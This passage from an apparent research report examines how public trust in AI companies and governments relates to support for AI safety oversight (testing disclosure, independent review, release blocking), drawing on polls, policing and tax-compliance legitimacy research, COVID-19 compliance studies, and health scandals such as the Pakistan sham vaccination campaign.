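People who distrusted the companies did not show less support for restraining them in either study. Distrust of government could still reduce support for strict measures somewhat, but the evidence is one American survey with modest effects that depend on how one measures trust.

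### Who should write the rules and who should check

Polls on specific measures find very large majorities in favour. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and reported the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported making AI companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review of such systems before deployment. 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

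These majorities probably include some people without a firm opinion. The shares for and against disclosure add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say they were unsure. Verasight also asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% said they were not sure.

Many people are suspicious of rules that the industry proposes for itself. In the same poll, 43% thought these proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought they were designed to do both equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say.

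This suspicion doesn't seem to turn people against oversight. If 43% of the sample suspected the industry's proposals and 89% supported independent review, at least 32% must have done both, which is about three-quarters of the suspicious group. By the same calculation, the minimum share of that group supporting the power to block a system is a little over half.

Suspicion could still hurt a bill that developers openly support, since opponents can cite that support as evidence that the bill serves the developers. Verasight did not test this, but a pollster could do so by describing the same bill to two groups and telling only one that AI companies favour it.

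*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) suggests that Americans care more about who tests AI systems than about who writes the rules. It reports a Gallup poll run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry between countries. Asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves, evidently with more than one answer allowed.

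Almost as many people wanted companies to work together on a shared set of rules (53%) as wanted the government to write the rules (54%), which resembles the small American preference for government in the conjoint experiment. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules. These results suggest that people object more to a company answering only to itself than to companies having a role.

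Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The question did not offer independent experts as an option, and the government's lead could disappear if it did.

### Supporting a rule and paying for it

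Disclosure and independent review require almost nothing of most people who support them, because the developer has to run the tests, publish the results and let the reviewers in. People can therefore easily favour these measures whether or not they trust the developer.

The Gallup poll comes closer to asking whether people would accept a drawback of oversight. Vigers and Lall found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Their figures imply that even among people who trust AI to make fair decisions, roughly three-quarters preferred the rules. Respondents still cared about progress, since 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But few people would notice slower progress in their own lives, because they have never used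 the models that would be delayed.

Trust in government seems to matter more when the public has to pay. Bullock and colleagues cite studies of environmental policy in which people who trusted the government were more willing to accept burdens such as high taxes. They also cite a study in which people who distrusted businesses were more likely to support punishing polluters. Pitlik and Kouba describe evidence from 29 European countries that people who thought public institutions were fair and efficient were more favourable to higher taxes and public spending.

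If AI follows this pattern, distrust of developers will help pass laws on audits and mandatory incident reports, because developers would do most of the work of complying. Support for shutdowns is harder to predict. The 80% in Verasight's poll supported a power to block a system's release, which would take nothing away from people who already use a chatbot. An order to shut down a service people rely on at work would interrupt their day, and to support it they would have to believe the government's reasons.

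Identity verification is the hardest case because it burdens users directly. None of these surveys asked whether people would support a law requiring them to show a passport to keep using a chatbot.

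## Legitimacy research on why people obey and help authorities

People who support a rule in a survey still have to decide whether to follow it when it applies to them. Researchers have studied that decision mainly with police forces and tax offices, which can punish people but can't watch everyone. Their theories imply that distrust reduces people's willingness to help an authority more than it reduces their compliance with rules that can be enforced. It is less certain that an authority can gain people's cooperation by treating them better, or that findings about the police apply to a company like OpenAI.

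### Fair procedure and the duty to obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities are entitled to obedience, and that they come to think so through fair treatment. Researchers call this procedural justice and usually divide it into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. A police officer who stops a driver gives her a voice by letting her explain herself before he decides what to do. He is neutral if he would treat any other driver the same way on the same facts. He shows respect by being polite and mindful of her rights, and trustworthy motives by making clear that he wants to keep the road safe rather than meet a quota. The fine is the same either way, but on Tyler's account a driver who feels fairly treated is more likely to accept it, to obey the law when no officer is around, and to call the police when she sees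 a crime.

Sunshine and Tyler tested this theory in two surveys of New Yorkers, one by post in 2001 with 586 replies and one by telephone in 2002 with 1,653 interviews. They asked how fair and how legitimate people thought the police were, how well the police fought crime, and how likely lawbreakers were to get caught. They also asked how often people obeyed everyday laws, such as those on parking and litter, and how likely they were to help the police, for example by reporting a crime.

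Perceived fairness predicted legitimacy better than anything else in the surveys, including how well people thought the police fought crime. Legitimacy predicted both obedience and willingness to help the police, but willingness to help more strongly. Other things being equal, New Yorkers who rated the legitimacy of the police one standard deviation above average were 0.30 standard deviations above average in willingness to help them in 2001 and 0.26 in 2002. For obeying the law, the figures were 0.22 and 0.14. People who expected lawbreakers to get caught also obeyed more in both surveys, but they were more willing to help the police only in 2002.

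All the factors Sunshine and Tyler measured, including income and education, together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in willingness to help and less than 10% of the variation in obedience. The data were also self-reported, and only 22% of the people who received the postal survey returned it.

The questionnaires probably exaggerate the link between fairness and legitimacy. In 2001, Sunshine and Tyler measured fairness partly by asking whether the police respect people's rights, and legitimacy partly by asking whether they protect people's basic rights. Anyone who agrees with one statement is likely to agree with the other. Only four of the 19 legitimacy questions concerned a duty to obey, while the rest concerned trust, pride and feelings such as respect or anger. The 2001 results therefore reveal little about people who distrust the police but accept their authority. An AI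 regulator in a country where few people trust the government would need to know how such people behave.

### Keeping a bargain

Margaret Levi puts more weight on what people get in return for obeying. She describes paying tax as quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but the state can punish those it catches not paying. Suppose a plumber earns £300 in cash that the tax office will almost certainly never discover. On Levi's account, the plumber will declare it if she believes that the government will spend the money roughly as promised and that other plumbers declare their cash too. If she loses either belief, she will stop declaring hers.

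In this account, punishment encourages compliance even among people who, like the plumber, don't expect to be caught. She pays her taxes more willingly if the tax office catches competitors who cheat, because then her honesty doesn't put her at a disadvantage.

Some of the research that Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) reviewed in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* fits Levi's conditions. Tax compliance was higher in Swiss cantons where citizens could vote on budget policy, as expected if people pay more willingly for things they have agreed to, though the cantons may differ in other ways that explain this. Kirchler and colleagues also argue that very low fines can undermine honest taxpayers' trust by making the authorities look unable to control cheats.

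Levi and Tyler have worked together and their accounts are compatible, but they imply different remedies for an authority that people distrust. On Tyler's theory, the authority should treat people better, while on Levi's it should keep its promises and catch cheats, because even a very polite tax inspector wouldn't reassure a plumber whose competitors were still hiding their cash.

### Trust and power together

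Kirchler and colleagues' "slippery slope" model explains tax compliance by an authority's power and taxpayers' trust in it. Power is the extent to which taxpayers expect the authority to detect and punish evasion. Trust is the extent to which they think it means well and works for the common good. Power produces enforced compliance, where people pay because they fear a fine, and trust produces voluntary compliance, where they pay because they feel they should. Two people who pay the same tax for these different reasons will probably behave differently if the audits stop.

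Trust and power each matter most when the other is weak. An authority that can't detect anything depends entirely on trust, while one that could detect and punish everything wouldn't need any. Real authorities fall in between, where trust and power also affect each other. People who trust a tax office may report companies that evade tax to it, which makes it more powerful. If they distrust it, they may take a routine audit as an accusation and feel entitled to hide more, which leads the office to audit them more aggressively. Trust is also easier to lose than to regain, which is why the relationship is described as a slippery slope.

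However, Kirchler and colleagues allow that tougher enforcement can also increase trust, because honest people like to see cheats caught. The model is therefore hard to refute, because it can't predict whether a crackdown will raise or lower trust unless we already know how people will interpret it.

*Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 14,509 students. Each student read one of four descriptions of an invented country, Varosia, and imagined running a business there. Varosia's tax authorities were either helpful, open and popular or the opposite, and either good or bad at catching tax evaders. The students then rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to pay honestly.

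The results imply that a man of average age would score about 4.9 if the authorities were neither trusted nor powerful, 6.3 if only trusted, 6.5 if only powerful, and 7.6 if both. Women scored about 0.3 points higher. Trust added 1.4 points under weak authorities and 1.1 under powerful ones, so strong enforcement removed only about a quarter of the loss from distrust.

Trust in the authorities increased students' intention to pay taxes in all 44 countries, and the authorities' power did so in every country except Pakistan. Overall, enforcement worked slightly less well where people trusted the authorities, although Batrancea and colleagues had expected it to work better there. This pattern was clear in only 13 countries. Describing the authorities as powerful also made students trust them slightly more, so enforcement doesn't seem to cause distrust by itself.

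Promising to pay tax in Varosia cost participants nothing, and most of them were economics or business students who may never have filed a tax return. Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2015), in *Testing the “slippery slope framework” among self-employed taxpayers*, similarly found that among 476 more experienced taxpayers, those who thought the tax system's procedures and outcomes were fair reported more voluntary compliance. But like the New York results, this is a correlation between opinions.

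### Whether fair treatment is the cause

A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 196 correlations from 64 studies of procedural justice, legitimacy and obedience to the law. People who thought the authorities acted fairly were more likely to consider them legitimate, and people who considered them legitimate were more likely to obey. Both links held in studies that followed the same people over time. Perceived fairness was also weakly linked to obedience independently of legitimacy across all the studies, but not reliably in those that followed people over time.

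These results fit Tyler's theory that fairness works by making people see authorities as legitimate. Following people over time also makes the reverse less likely, that law-abiding people come to think well of the police because they rarely get into trouble. Some other factor could still influence how fair people think the police are, how legitimate they consider them, and whether they obey the law.

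Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that a lifetime of family, community, culture and history, and not just a few encounters with officers, shapes people's opinions of the police. They think this background probably explains why people who consider the police fair also tend to obey the law. For example, a girl whose parents admire the police will probably think a traffic stop was fair, believe that officers deserve obedience, and keep the law. Her classmate, who grew up hearing about police brutality, may think an identical stop was unfair. Comparing people like these two would produce the correlations that Tyler's theory predicts, even if the officer's manner had no effect on any of them.

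Nagin and Telep also doubt that fairer policing would do much to reduce violence and theft, because people consider those acts wrong whatever they think of the police. By the same reasoning, legitimacy should matter more for rules against acts that few people would consider wrong in themselves, such as using a chatbot without showing a passport.

Nagin and Telep had first made their case in a 2017 exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13). Tyler conceded that little research had tested the theory within policing, but argued that extensive research in social psychology and management made it plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep replied that the two sides now agreed about the evidence but disagreed about how to present it to policymakers. They thought policymakers should be told plainly that the evidence was weak.

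Studies that change what the police do provide better evidence. *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) reviewed police-led programmes in which officers tried to improve legitimacy or used at least one element of procedural justice when talking to people. On average, these programmes increased compliance, cooperation, and satisfaction and confidence in the police. They also seemed to improve legitimacy, but that result could have been due to chance. This fits poorly with Tyler's theory, which treats legitimacy as the step between fair treatment and cooperation. However, researchers measure legitimacy in several ways, which may have hidden an effect.

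*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial at 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers gave 14 officers 40 hours of training in procedural justice and compared them with 14 officers who had half a day of training in patrol tactics and data collection. Observers rode along with both groups without knowing which officers had received the longer training. Officers with the longer training were more respectful, listened more and made over 60% fewer arrests.

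During the nine months of the trial, recorded crime on the trained officers' streets was 14% lower than if it had followed the trend on the other streets. Residents there also became less likely than other residents to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. But they did not come to see the police as clearly fairer or more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the theory that fair treatment works through legitimacy.

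The trial could have missed a small effect on legitimacy, because trained officers provided only about 50–60% of the policing on their streets and residents still met untrained ones. Even so, residents noticed less harassment without changing their minds about the institution, as one would expect if Nagin and Telep are right.

Other studies disagree about whether fair treatment affects legitimacy. Posch found that it does, using a Scottish field trial and several experiments with people recruited online. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined the order of events among young offenders and left it unclear whether police fairness makes them see the police as more legitimate. Opinions about a single or imagined encounter may be easier to influence than opinions formed over years. Researchers have also looked for effects on real behaviour by counting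 calls to the police after publicised police violence, and by comparing how trusting and distrustful people followed pandemic rules.

Together, the experiments suggest that fair treatment improves how people respond to an encounter more reliably than it improves their opinion of the institution. If so, an AI company that handles a request fairly could get more cooperation, even from people who still distrust it.

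### From police forces to AI companies

The police can claim a right to obedience because they hold public office, which OpenAI does not. Its users presumably follow its terms because they want the service rather than out of duty, so Tyler's account of felt obligation explains little about how they respond to a request that comes from the company alone. The account may apply when a law requires the company to make the request. A user who thinks legislators have the right to demand age checks might comply for that reason, but she would still have to give her identity document to a company she distrusts.

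*Procedural justice in policing*, from the Illinois criminal justice agency ICJIA, traces the idea of procedural justice to research on fairness within and between private organisations, so it is not unique to the state. Sunshine and Tyler also cite earlier findings from workplaces. Employees can leave, as chatbot users can, but they deal with the same managers for years and have accepted those managers' right to give instructions. A chatbot user may never speak to anyone at the company. The programmes that Mazerolle and colleagues reviewed relied on officers talking with people, so a courteous message on a verification screen may achieve much less.

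A developer could easily provide some elements of procedural justice by letting people appeal failed checks, applying the same rules to everyone and politely explaining why it is asking. Showing trustworthy motives would be harder. In the trial by Weisburd and colleagues, this was the only one of the four elements on which the trained officers did not clearly do better than the other officers. AI companies also start at a disadvantage, since more than three-quarters of Americans in the CBS News poll thought they were trying to give themselves more power.

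Users who distrust a chatbot's maker can also cancel their accounts, whereas people who distrust the police cannot switch to a rival force and stay in the city, where researchers can survey them and count their offences. When users leave, the company's figures describe only those who stayed. A developer that lost a fifth of its users over an identity check could truthfully report that nearly all its users had passed it. Leaving would be harder if the law required every major service to check identity, but people could still turn to models that run on their own computers.

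Making a request feel fair can also help a company gain cooperation it doesn't deserve. *The limits of procedural justice* similarly argues that police tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. A respectful verification screen can persuade people to upload passport photos without making the contractor behind it any more likely to store them safely.

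### Mandatory rules and voluntary requests

The theories have different implications for a rule that an authority can enforce and a request that people are free to ignore.

| Theory | People follow a mandatory rule if | People grant a voluntary request if |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure | They accept the rule-maker's right to decide and think officials apply the rule fairly | They think that whoever is asking treats people fairly |
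| Kept bargains | The authority keeps its promises and catches people who cheat | Whoever is asking does something worthwhile in return, and others seem to be helping too |
| Trust and power | They trust the authority or expect it to catch them | They trust whoever is asking, who has no power to punish a refusal |

Distrust of a developer should therefore do the most harm when the developer asks users for a favour, such as reporting a dangerous answer through a form on its website. Levi's theory suggests that the developer could get more reports by telling people what it changed because of their report. Tyler's suggests that giving them a proper hearing would help even if nothing changed. A developer could test this by randomly varying the replies it sends and comparing how many people report again.

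Distrust of the developer may lead users and employees to report to a regulator they trust instead. Their reports would increase the regulator's power over the developer, much as tips about tax evasion help a trusted tax office. Distrust of the regulator would weaken this kind of reporting.

Even when the law requires an identity check, users can decline it by closing the page. Trust should therefore matter more than the word "mandatory" suggests, except for people who need the service too much to leave.

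Only a few large developers have to comply with audits and shutdown orders, so penalties could replace much of the trust that a tax office needs from millions of people. But penalties can't make the public believe an auditor. Fair procedures might help, since Tyler's theory implies that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Users might be more patient with a shutdown if the government published its reasons and let the developer respond.

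Methods that encourage developers to cooperate with a regulator could also make the public trust it less. Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher (2014), in *Cooperative tax compliance*, describe cooperative strategies that several European countries have adopted towards taxpayers, under names such as "horizontal monitoring". An AI regulator that took a similar approach might persuade developers to disclose problems it would never have found by itself. But people who already distrust those developers could easily see the arrangement as collusion and stop believing the regulator when it declares a model safe.

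## Correlations between trust and compliance in the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, governments asked almost everyone to change how they lived but could monitor only a few of them. Researchers in dozens of countries asked people whether they were complying and whom they trusted. People who trusted the authorities usually complied slightly more, but the difference depended on whom they trusted and what they had to do. The surveys asked mostly about governments, health agencies and doctors, so they are better evidence about trust in overseers than about trust in companies such as OpenAI.

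### How much more trusting people complied

*Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 426 estimates from 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations. Political trust had an average correlation of 0.11 with compliance with public health measures and 0.10 with being vaccinated or willing to be. Its correlation with belief in conspiracy theories was stronger, at −0.23. Political trust had no clear link to how dangerous people thought the virus was.

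A correlation of 0.11 is small. If trust and compliance both follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the more trusting person will also be the more compliant about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if trust made no difference. If 10% of people refuse a request, the refusal rate would be about 11.5% in the less trusting half of the population and 8.5% in the more trusting half. If chatbot users behaved like this when a developer asked for their passports, making the less trusting half as willing as the more trusting half would only reduce overall refusals from 10% to 8.5%.

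But the average may not apply to a particular country, because nearly all the variation between the estimates reflects real differences rather than chance. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.34 in North America, 0.15 in Europe, and close to zero in the other regions studied, which did not include Africa. Devine and colleagues could not explain the regional gap, though they suggest that public health rules may have been more politicised in some countries. With a correlation of 0.34, the more trusting of two people would be the more compliant about 61 times in 100. Distrust could therefore reduce compliance with a rule for American users considerably more than the worldwide average suggests.

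*Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) pooled 329 estimates from 61 papers on what political trust predicts. Trust had a correlation of 0.13 with pandemic behaviour and attitudes, compared with 0.09 for support for environmental policy and 0.06 for voting in elections. The average size of the correlation across all outcomes was 0.08, so trust predicts pandemic compliance relatively well. This analysis presumably shares some studies with the previous one, so it only partly confirms the earlier result.

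Devine also found that trust had practically no correlation with protests and other informal political participation, which counts against the idea that distrust moves people to act. Distrustful people were slightly more likely to vote for parties that challenge the mainstream, but Devine concludes that they mostly withdraw from politics. Reporting a chatbot's dangerous answer isn't much like joining a protest, but this result gives no reason to expect that distrust of the authorities alone would lead many people to report one.

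### Studies that did not find the expected link

The link between trust and compliance looks weaker when studies are counted than when their results are averaged. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026), a University of Haifa review of research from 62 countries, found that 88 of 151 studies reported the expected positive link. The other 63, or 42%, reported non-significant, mixed or negative results, so fewer than 42% found that more trusting people complied less.

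If the true link is positive but small, we should expect many non-significant results. A correlation of 0.11 would fail to reach significance in about half of surveys of 300 people. Negative correlations need a different explanation, and at least two are plausible.

People tend to follow the advice of those they trust, even when it is bad advice. Devine and colleagues found that Americans who trusted President Trump complied less with health measures, viewed vaccination less favourably and believed more conspiracy theories. Those who trusted other American institutions generally showed the opposite pattern. Similarly, if the head of an AI company dismissed a legally required age check as pointless, the users who trusted the company most might be the most likely to evade it.

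Trust can also make people feel safe enough to stop taking precautions. *Trust as a catalyst* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes research on the worst-hit parts of Italy, where people became less willing to follow restrictions because the regional authorities seemed to be coping well. Similarly, a chatbot user who trusts the developer might not report a dangerous answer because she assumes the company has already noticed it.

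### Leaders, health agencies and doctors

Devine and colleagues found that trust in government better predicted compliance, while trust in public health authorities better predicted vaccination.

| Whom people trusted | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Public health authorities | 0.06, which could be chance | 0.18 |

One possible reason is that people who accept a new vaccine have to rely on expert judgement that it is safe, but they can stay at home without relying on experts. If so, believing an audit should depend more on trust in an expert body, and tolerating a shutdown more on trust in the government. Devine's wider analysis found that it mattered little which institution people trusted, but it combined all its outcomes, from voting to immigration policy, which could hide a pattern like this.

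Badman, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, distinguished trust in health agencies from trust in politicians. In late 2020, they asked 3,369 people in twelve countries and territories how much of the time they wore masks and kept their distance in situations where experts would advise it. Other things being equal, people one standard deviation above average in trust in national public health institutions reported keeping their distance 2.4 percentage points more of the time and wearing masks 2.1 points more, though the mask result is less certain. Trust in national political leaders made no detectable difference to either behavior.

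The title's "determines" is too strong for a single survey. Like Devine and colleagues, Badman and colleagues found that trust in a particular leader does not generally predict compliance, but the two studies' results differ on trust in health agencies. Some people who say they trust "the government" may be thinking of its health department, which would blur the comparison in the pooled studies. Badman and colleagues' participants were also younger, better educated and less conservative than the general population in most places, so it is hard to say which result is closer to the truth.

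Badman and colleagues also asked about trust in employers, the closest this research comes to measuring trust in companies. They detected no link between that trust and mask wearing or distancing. But employers hadn't written the national rules, so we can't infer from this result what would happen if a company made the request itself.

The survey also measured how open people thought the authorities were, for example in explaining decisions and admitting uncertainty. People who saw more openness trusted the authorities more and, if the statistical model has the direction of causation right, complied more as a result. Among people with the same level of trust, those who saw more openness complied no more than others, and in some of the models slightly less. A developer that publishes its safety tests may therefore gain little cooperation from readers whose trust in it does not increase.

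Trusted doctors may be able to make up for a government that people distrust. For *Public Trust and Policy Compliance during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Saechang, Yu and Li (2021) surveyed 809 people in Thailand in February and March 2020. Only 21% trusted the central government, but 80% trusted doctors, and well over 90% said they had adopted each of the main recommended precautions. How often people took precautions correlated at 0.25 with trust in health professionals and only 0.07 with trust in the government. Once Saechang and colleagues accounted for trust in professionals, trust in the government had almost no link with taking precautions.

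Saechang and colleagues infer that trust in the government increases compliance by making people trust professionals. A single survey cannot show which kind of trust came first. Respondents who trusted their doctors may have become more favourable to the government because a physician served as spokesman for its COVID-19 task force. Respondents were also recruited through personal contacts, and most were university-educated. Even so, they evidently did not need to trust the government to wash their hands and wear masks.

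This combination of attitudes also appears outside Thailand. *Trust and Compliance with COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors during the Pandemic* (Ayalon, 2021) grouped 376 Israelis by whom they trusted. The largest group, with 178 people, had little trust in the government but a lot in science and their own doctors. A smaller group of 108 distrusted everyone they were asked about. People like those in the first group might believe an independent expert who examined an AI model even if they would ignore a minister, but people like those in the second would probably believe neither.

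### Enforced rules and voluntary measures

The pooled correlations combine requests that were enforced to very different degrees. Nobody could check whether people washed their hands at home, while police enforced lockdowns in some places. Trust should matter less where enforcement is strong, so a weak correlation can mean that enforcement is working rather than that trust is unimportant. The Haifa review found that a behaviour's legal status seemed to affect whether studies linked it to trust.

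Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure among 1,395 university students in China in late 2022, when the government was lifting its isolation rules. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average compliance was 4.79 for enforced measures, such as testing and staying indoors during lockdowns, and 4.24 for masks, handwashing and distancing. The highest score, 4.85, was for showing a health code and travel card, the closest thing in these studies to an identity check. People who refused couldn't move around freely, which is a much greater loss than a chatbot user faces for refusing to show a passport.

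Students who were more satisfied with the government complied more with both kinds of measure. The link was slightly stronger for masks, handwashing and distancing (0.28) than for the enforced measures (0.21). Legitimacy research would predict this difference, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Also, nearly everyone complied with the enforced measures, which left little variation for trust to explain.

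The PsyCorona survey offers better evidence that trust matters more for voluntary help. In *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used responses from 23,733 people in 23 countries, collected in April and May 2020. They analysed the data in 75 ways to check that the result didn't depend on one arbitrary choice. People who trusted their government more reported more handwashing, avoidance of crowds and self-quarantine in all 75 analyses, with a typical coefficient of 0.17. The link between trust and willingness to help others through the pandemic was stronger, at 0.23.

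Both links weakened when Han and colleagues adjusted for everything they had measured, including whether people thought official messages were clear and the government well organised. The coefficient fell to about 0.12 for health precautions and 0.18 for helping others. Saying in a survey that you are willing to help also takes little effort. Two of the three questions on trust were about the country's ability to fight the virus or its economic effects, and the single question about trusting the government gave weaker results than the three combined.

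Trust may also affect how much governments gain from making rules stricter. *Does high public trust amplify compliance with stringent COVID-19 government health guidelines* (2021), an analysis of data from 102,627 people, reports that compliance rose as restrictions became stricter, and that high trust in the government doubled this effect. In the Varosia tax experiment, by contrast, stronger enforcement worked slightly less well among people who trusted the authorities. The two results are compatible because stricter rules require more of people but don't necessarily make them more likely to get caught. If the pandemic result applies to AI, a distrusted government would gain relatively little by requiring more documents from chatbot users without also making the check harder to avoid.

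### Fear as a substitute for trust

British people complied widely with the first lockdown even though few trusted their government. One explanation is that they were afraid of the virus. In *Coronavirus restrictions*, Seyd describes a study with Feifei Bu that tested this in Austria, Britain and Germany, using seven rounds of surveys between April 2020 and February 2021. Trust was strongly linked to compliance only among people who had little fear of COVID-19, and the link weakened as fear increased.

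In *The dangers of distrustful complacency*, Lalot, Heering and colleagues (2020) found that low concern about the virus and low trust in the government combined to make people less willing to follow restrictions. They studied 372 people in Italy and France in March 2020.

Contrary to what one might expect, Seyd did not find that trust became more important as fear wore off. In Austria, both fear and trust became more strongly linked to compliance between April and June 2020. The link with fear then weakened until December, while the link with trust varied little until it strengthened again in February. The results in Britain and Germany were broadly similar.

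Most people asked to verify their identity to use a chatbot are presumably not afraid, so their trust in whoever is asking may affect compliance more than the pandemic averages suggest. If an emergency shutdown followed an alarming incident, fear might lead people to accept it at first, whatever they thought of the government, but that fear might not last if a department kept a popular service offline for weeks.

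### Self-reports and the direction of cause

Almost all of these studies rely on self-reported behaviour. People who trust the authorities may be keener to appear obedient, which would exaggerate the link between trust and compliance. *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* (2020) avoids this problem by comparing movement data from European regions with pre-pandemic measures of political trust. After governments announced lockdowns, people in high-trust regions cut non-essential movement more than people in low-trust regions did. Self-reporting therefore cannot explain the whole link, although high-trust regions may also have had more people who could work from home.

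Compliance could also increase trust, since someone who has spent two months indoors has a reason to believe the government was right to ask. Devine and colleagues think this is less likely than trust leading to compliance. In a later analysis, Devine takes the problem more seriously and says that most of the outcomes researchers attribute to political trust could plausibly affect it in return. In that analysis, 77% of the data came from observational comparisons at a single point in time and only 6% from experiments.

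Han and colleagues' follow-up surveys of 7,785 PsyCorona participants, some as late as September 2020, give better evidence on whether trust or compliance came first. Most people relaxed their precautions over time, but those who had trusted the government at the start did so more slowly. The gap between a fairly trusting person and a fairly distrustful one apparently widened by only about 0.04 points on a seven-point scale every hundred days. In the 14 high-income countries, out of 23 in total, there was no clear difference.

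Few other studies have followed people in this way. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions*, a review of longitudinal research, found only three studies on distrust and pandemic measures other than vaccines. They generally suggested that distrustful people later supported the measures less, but one had just 214 participants. As in the research on policing, another factor, such as people's politics, could have influenced both their trust and their behaviour. Studies in which an outside event or an experiment changed people's trust are better able to rule that out.

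## Events and field experiments that changed trust in health authorities

When a scandal gives some people a reason to distrust doctors but barely affects others, researchers can compare what the two groups do next. This comparison is better evidence of cause than the pandemic correlations because earlier differences in politics or upbringing are less likely to explain the result. The studies suggest that abuse by one health authority reduces cooperation with others, sometimes for decades, and that clinics and governments can win cooperation by answering to local people. None of the studies involves a private company asking its customers for something.

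### A sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children living there. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who began offering hepatitis B vaccinations in the city that March. Neither the health workers he hired nor Pakistan's health authorities knew about the spying. *The Guardian* revealed the ruse in July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. Islamist groups had long claimed that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims, and the Pakistani Taliban could now also cite a real case of vaccinations being used for spying.

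Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured the effect using survey data on nearly 19,000 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Pakistani parents usually get their child a first polio dose within three months of birth or not at all. Parents of children born from July 2011 onwards therefore decided after the news broke, while most parents of children born before March 2011 had already decided.

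The researchers then compared districts by how many people had voted for Islamist parties in 2008, since parents in districts with more of these voters were probably more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's messages. If, for example, the share of babies with a first dose fell from 50% to 48% in a district with few Islamist voters and from 50% to 42% in a district with many, the researchers would attribute the extra 6-point drop to the ruse and the propaganda that followed.

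For each standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by a further 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. Vaccination rates for measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. Districts with one standard deviation more support for these parties also had about 0.8 extra polio cases a year, nearly as many as the average district had in total.

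Parents seem to have avoided vaccinators, rather than the reverse. Official records show that the number of vaccination drives changed no differently in districts with more Islamist voters than in other districts. Parents in the districts with more Islamist voters also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant.

The effect of the ruse is harder to separate from that of the propaganda. The mainstream media had covered the ruse thoroughly, but vaccination fell more in districts where many people ignored those media, so learning about the ruse from the news probably wasn't enough to put parents off. For two of the three vaccines, the fall was also about 3 points larger for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls. But the Taliban had spread such rumours before 2011, and Martinez-Bravo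 and Stegmann argue that the ruse made them more believable.

The study's method also can't detect a loss of trust that was equal across districts. There is little sign of one, because in the districts with the fewest Islamist voters, children were about as likely to be vaccinated after the news as before it. The damage seems to have been worst where an organised group was ready to exploit the scandal. By analogy, one proven case of an AI company misusing its customers' passports could make false stories about other companies easier to spread.

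### The Tuskegee study and its disputed effects

For decades in the mid-20th century, American researchers observed how syphilis progressed in hundreds of black men in Macon County, Alabama, without telling them the truth or giving them an effective treatment that was available. The public learned of the experiment, the Tuskegee study, in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, compared older black men with other groups before and after the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, and at different distances from Macon County, where the study took place. The disclosure coincided with more mistrust of medicine among older black men, fewer visits to doctors and hospitals, and more deaths. They estimate that it reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years. That would account for about 35% of the 1980 gap between black and white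 men, and 25% of the gap between black men and black women.

These effects are very large for a piece of news, and other researchers have questioned them. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men’s health* pointed out early on that another change around 1972 could explain the pattern. For example, the data could look much the same if medical care near Macon County began improving faster for white men and for women than for black men at about that time.

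A later article in *Econ Journal Watch*, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reanalysed the data and concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker had relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and had no credible evidence that the experiment increased deaths among black men. It still accepts that the experiment could plausibly have made black people distrust the medical profession.

The dispute is therefore mainly about deaths, which are several steps removed from trust. For the experiment to affect death rates, a man has to hear about it, lose trust in his own doctor, stop going, and then die of something the doctor would have caught. Mistrust could be widespread without visibly changing death rates. The figure of 1.5 years is too uncertain to show how much a scandal can do, and the Pakistani study is a better guide because it directly measured whether people accepted a service.

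### Forced treatment in colonial Central Africa

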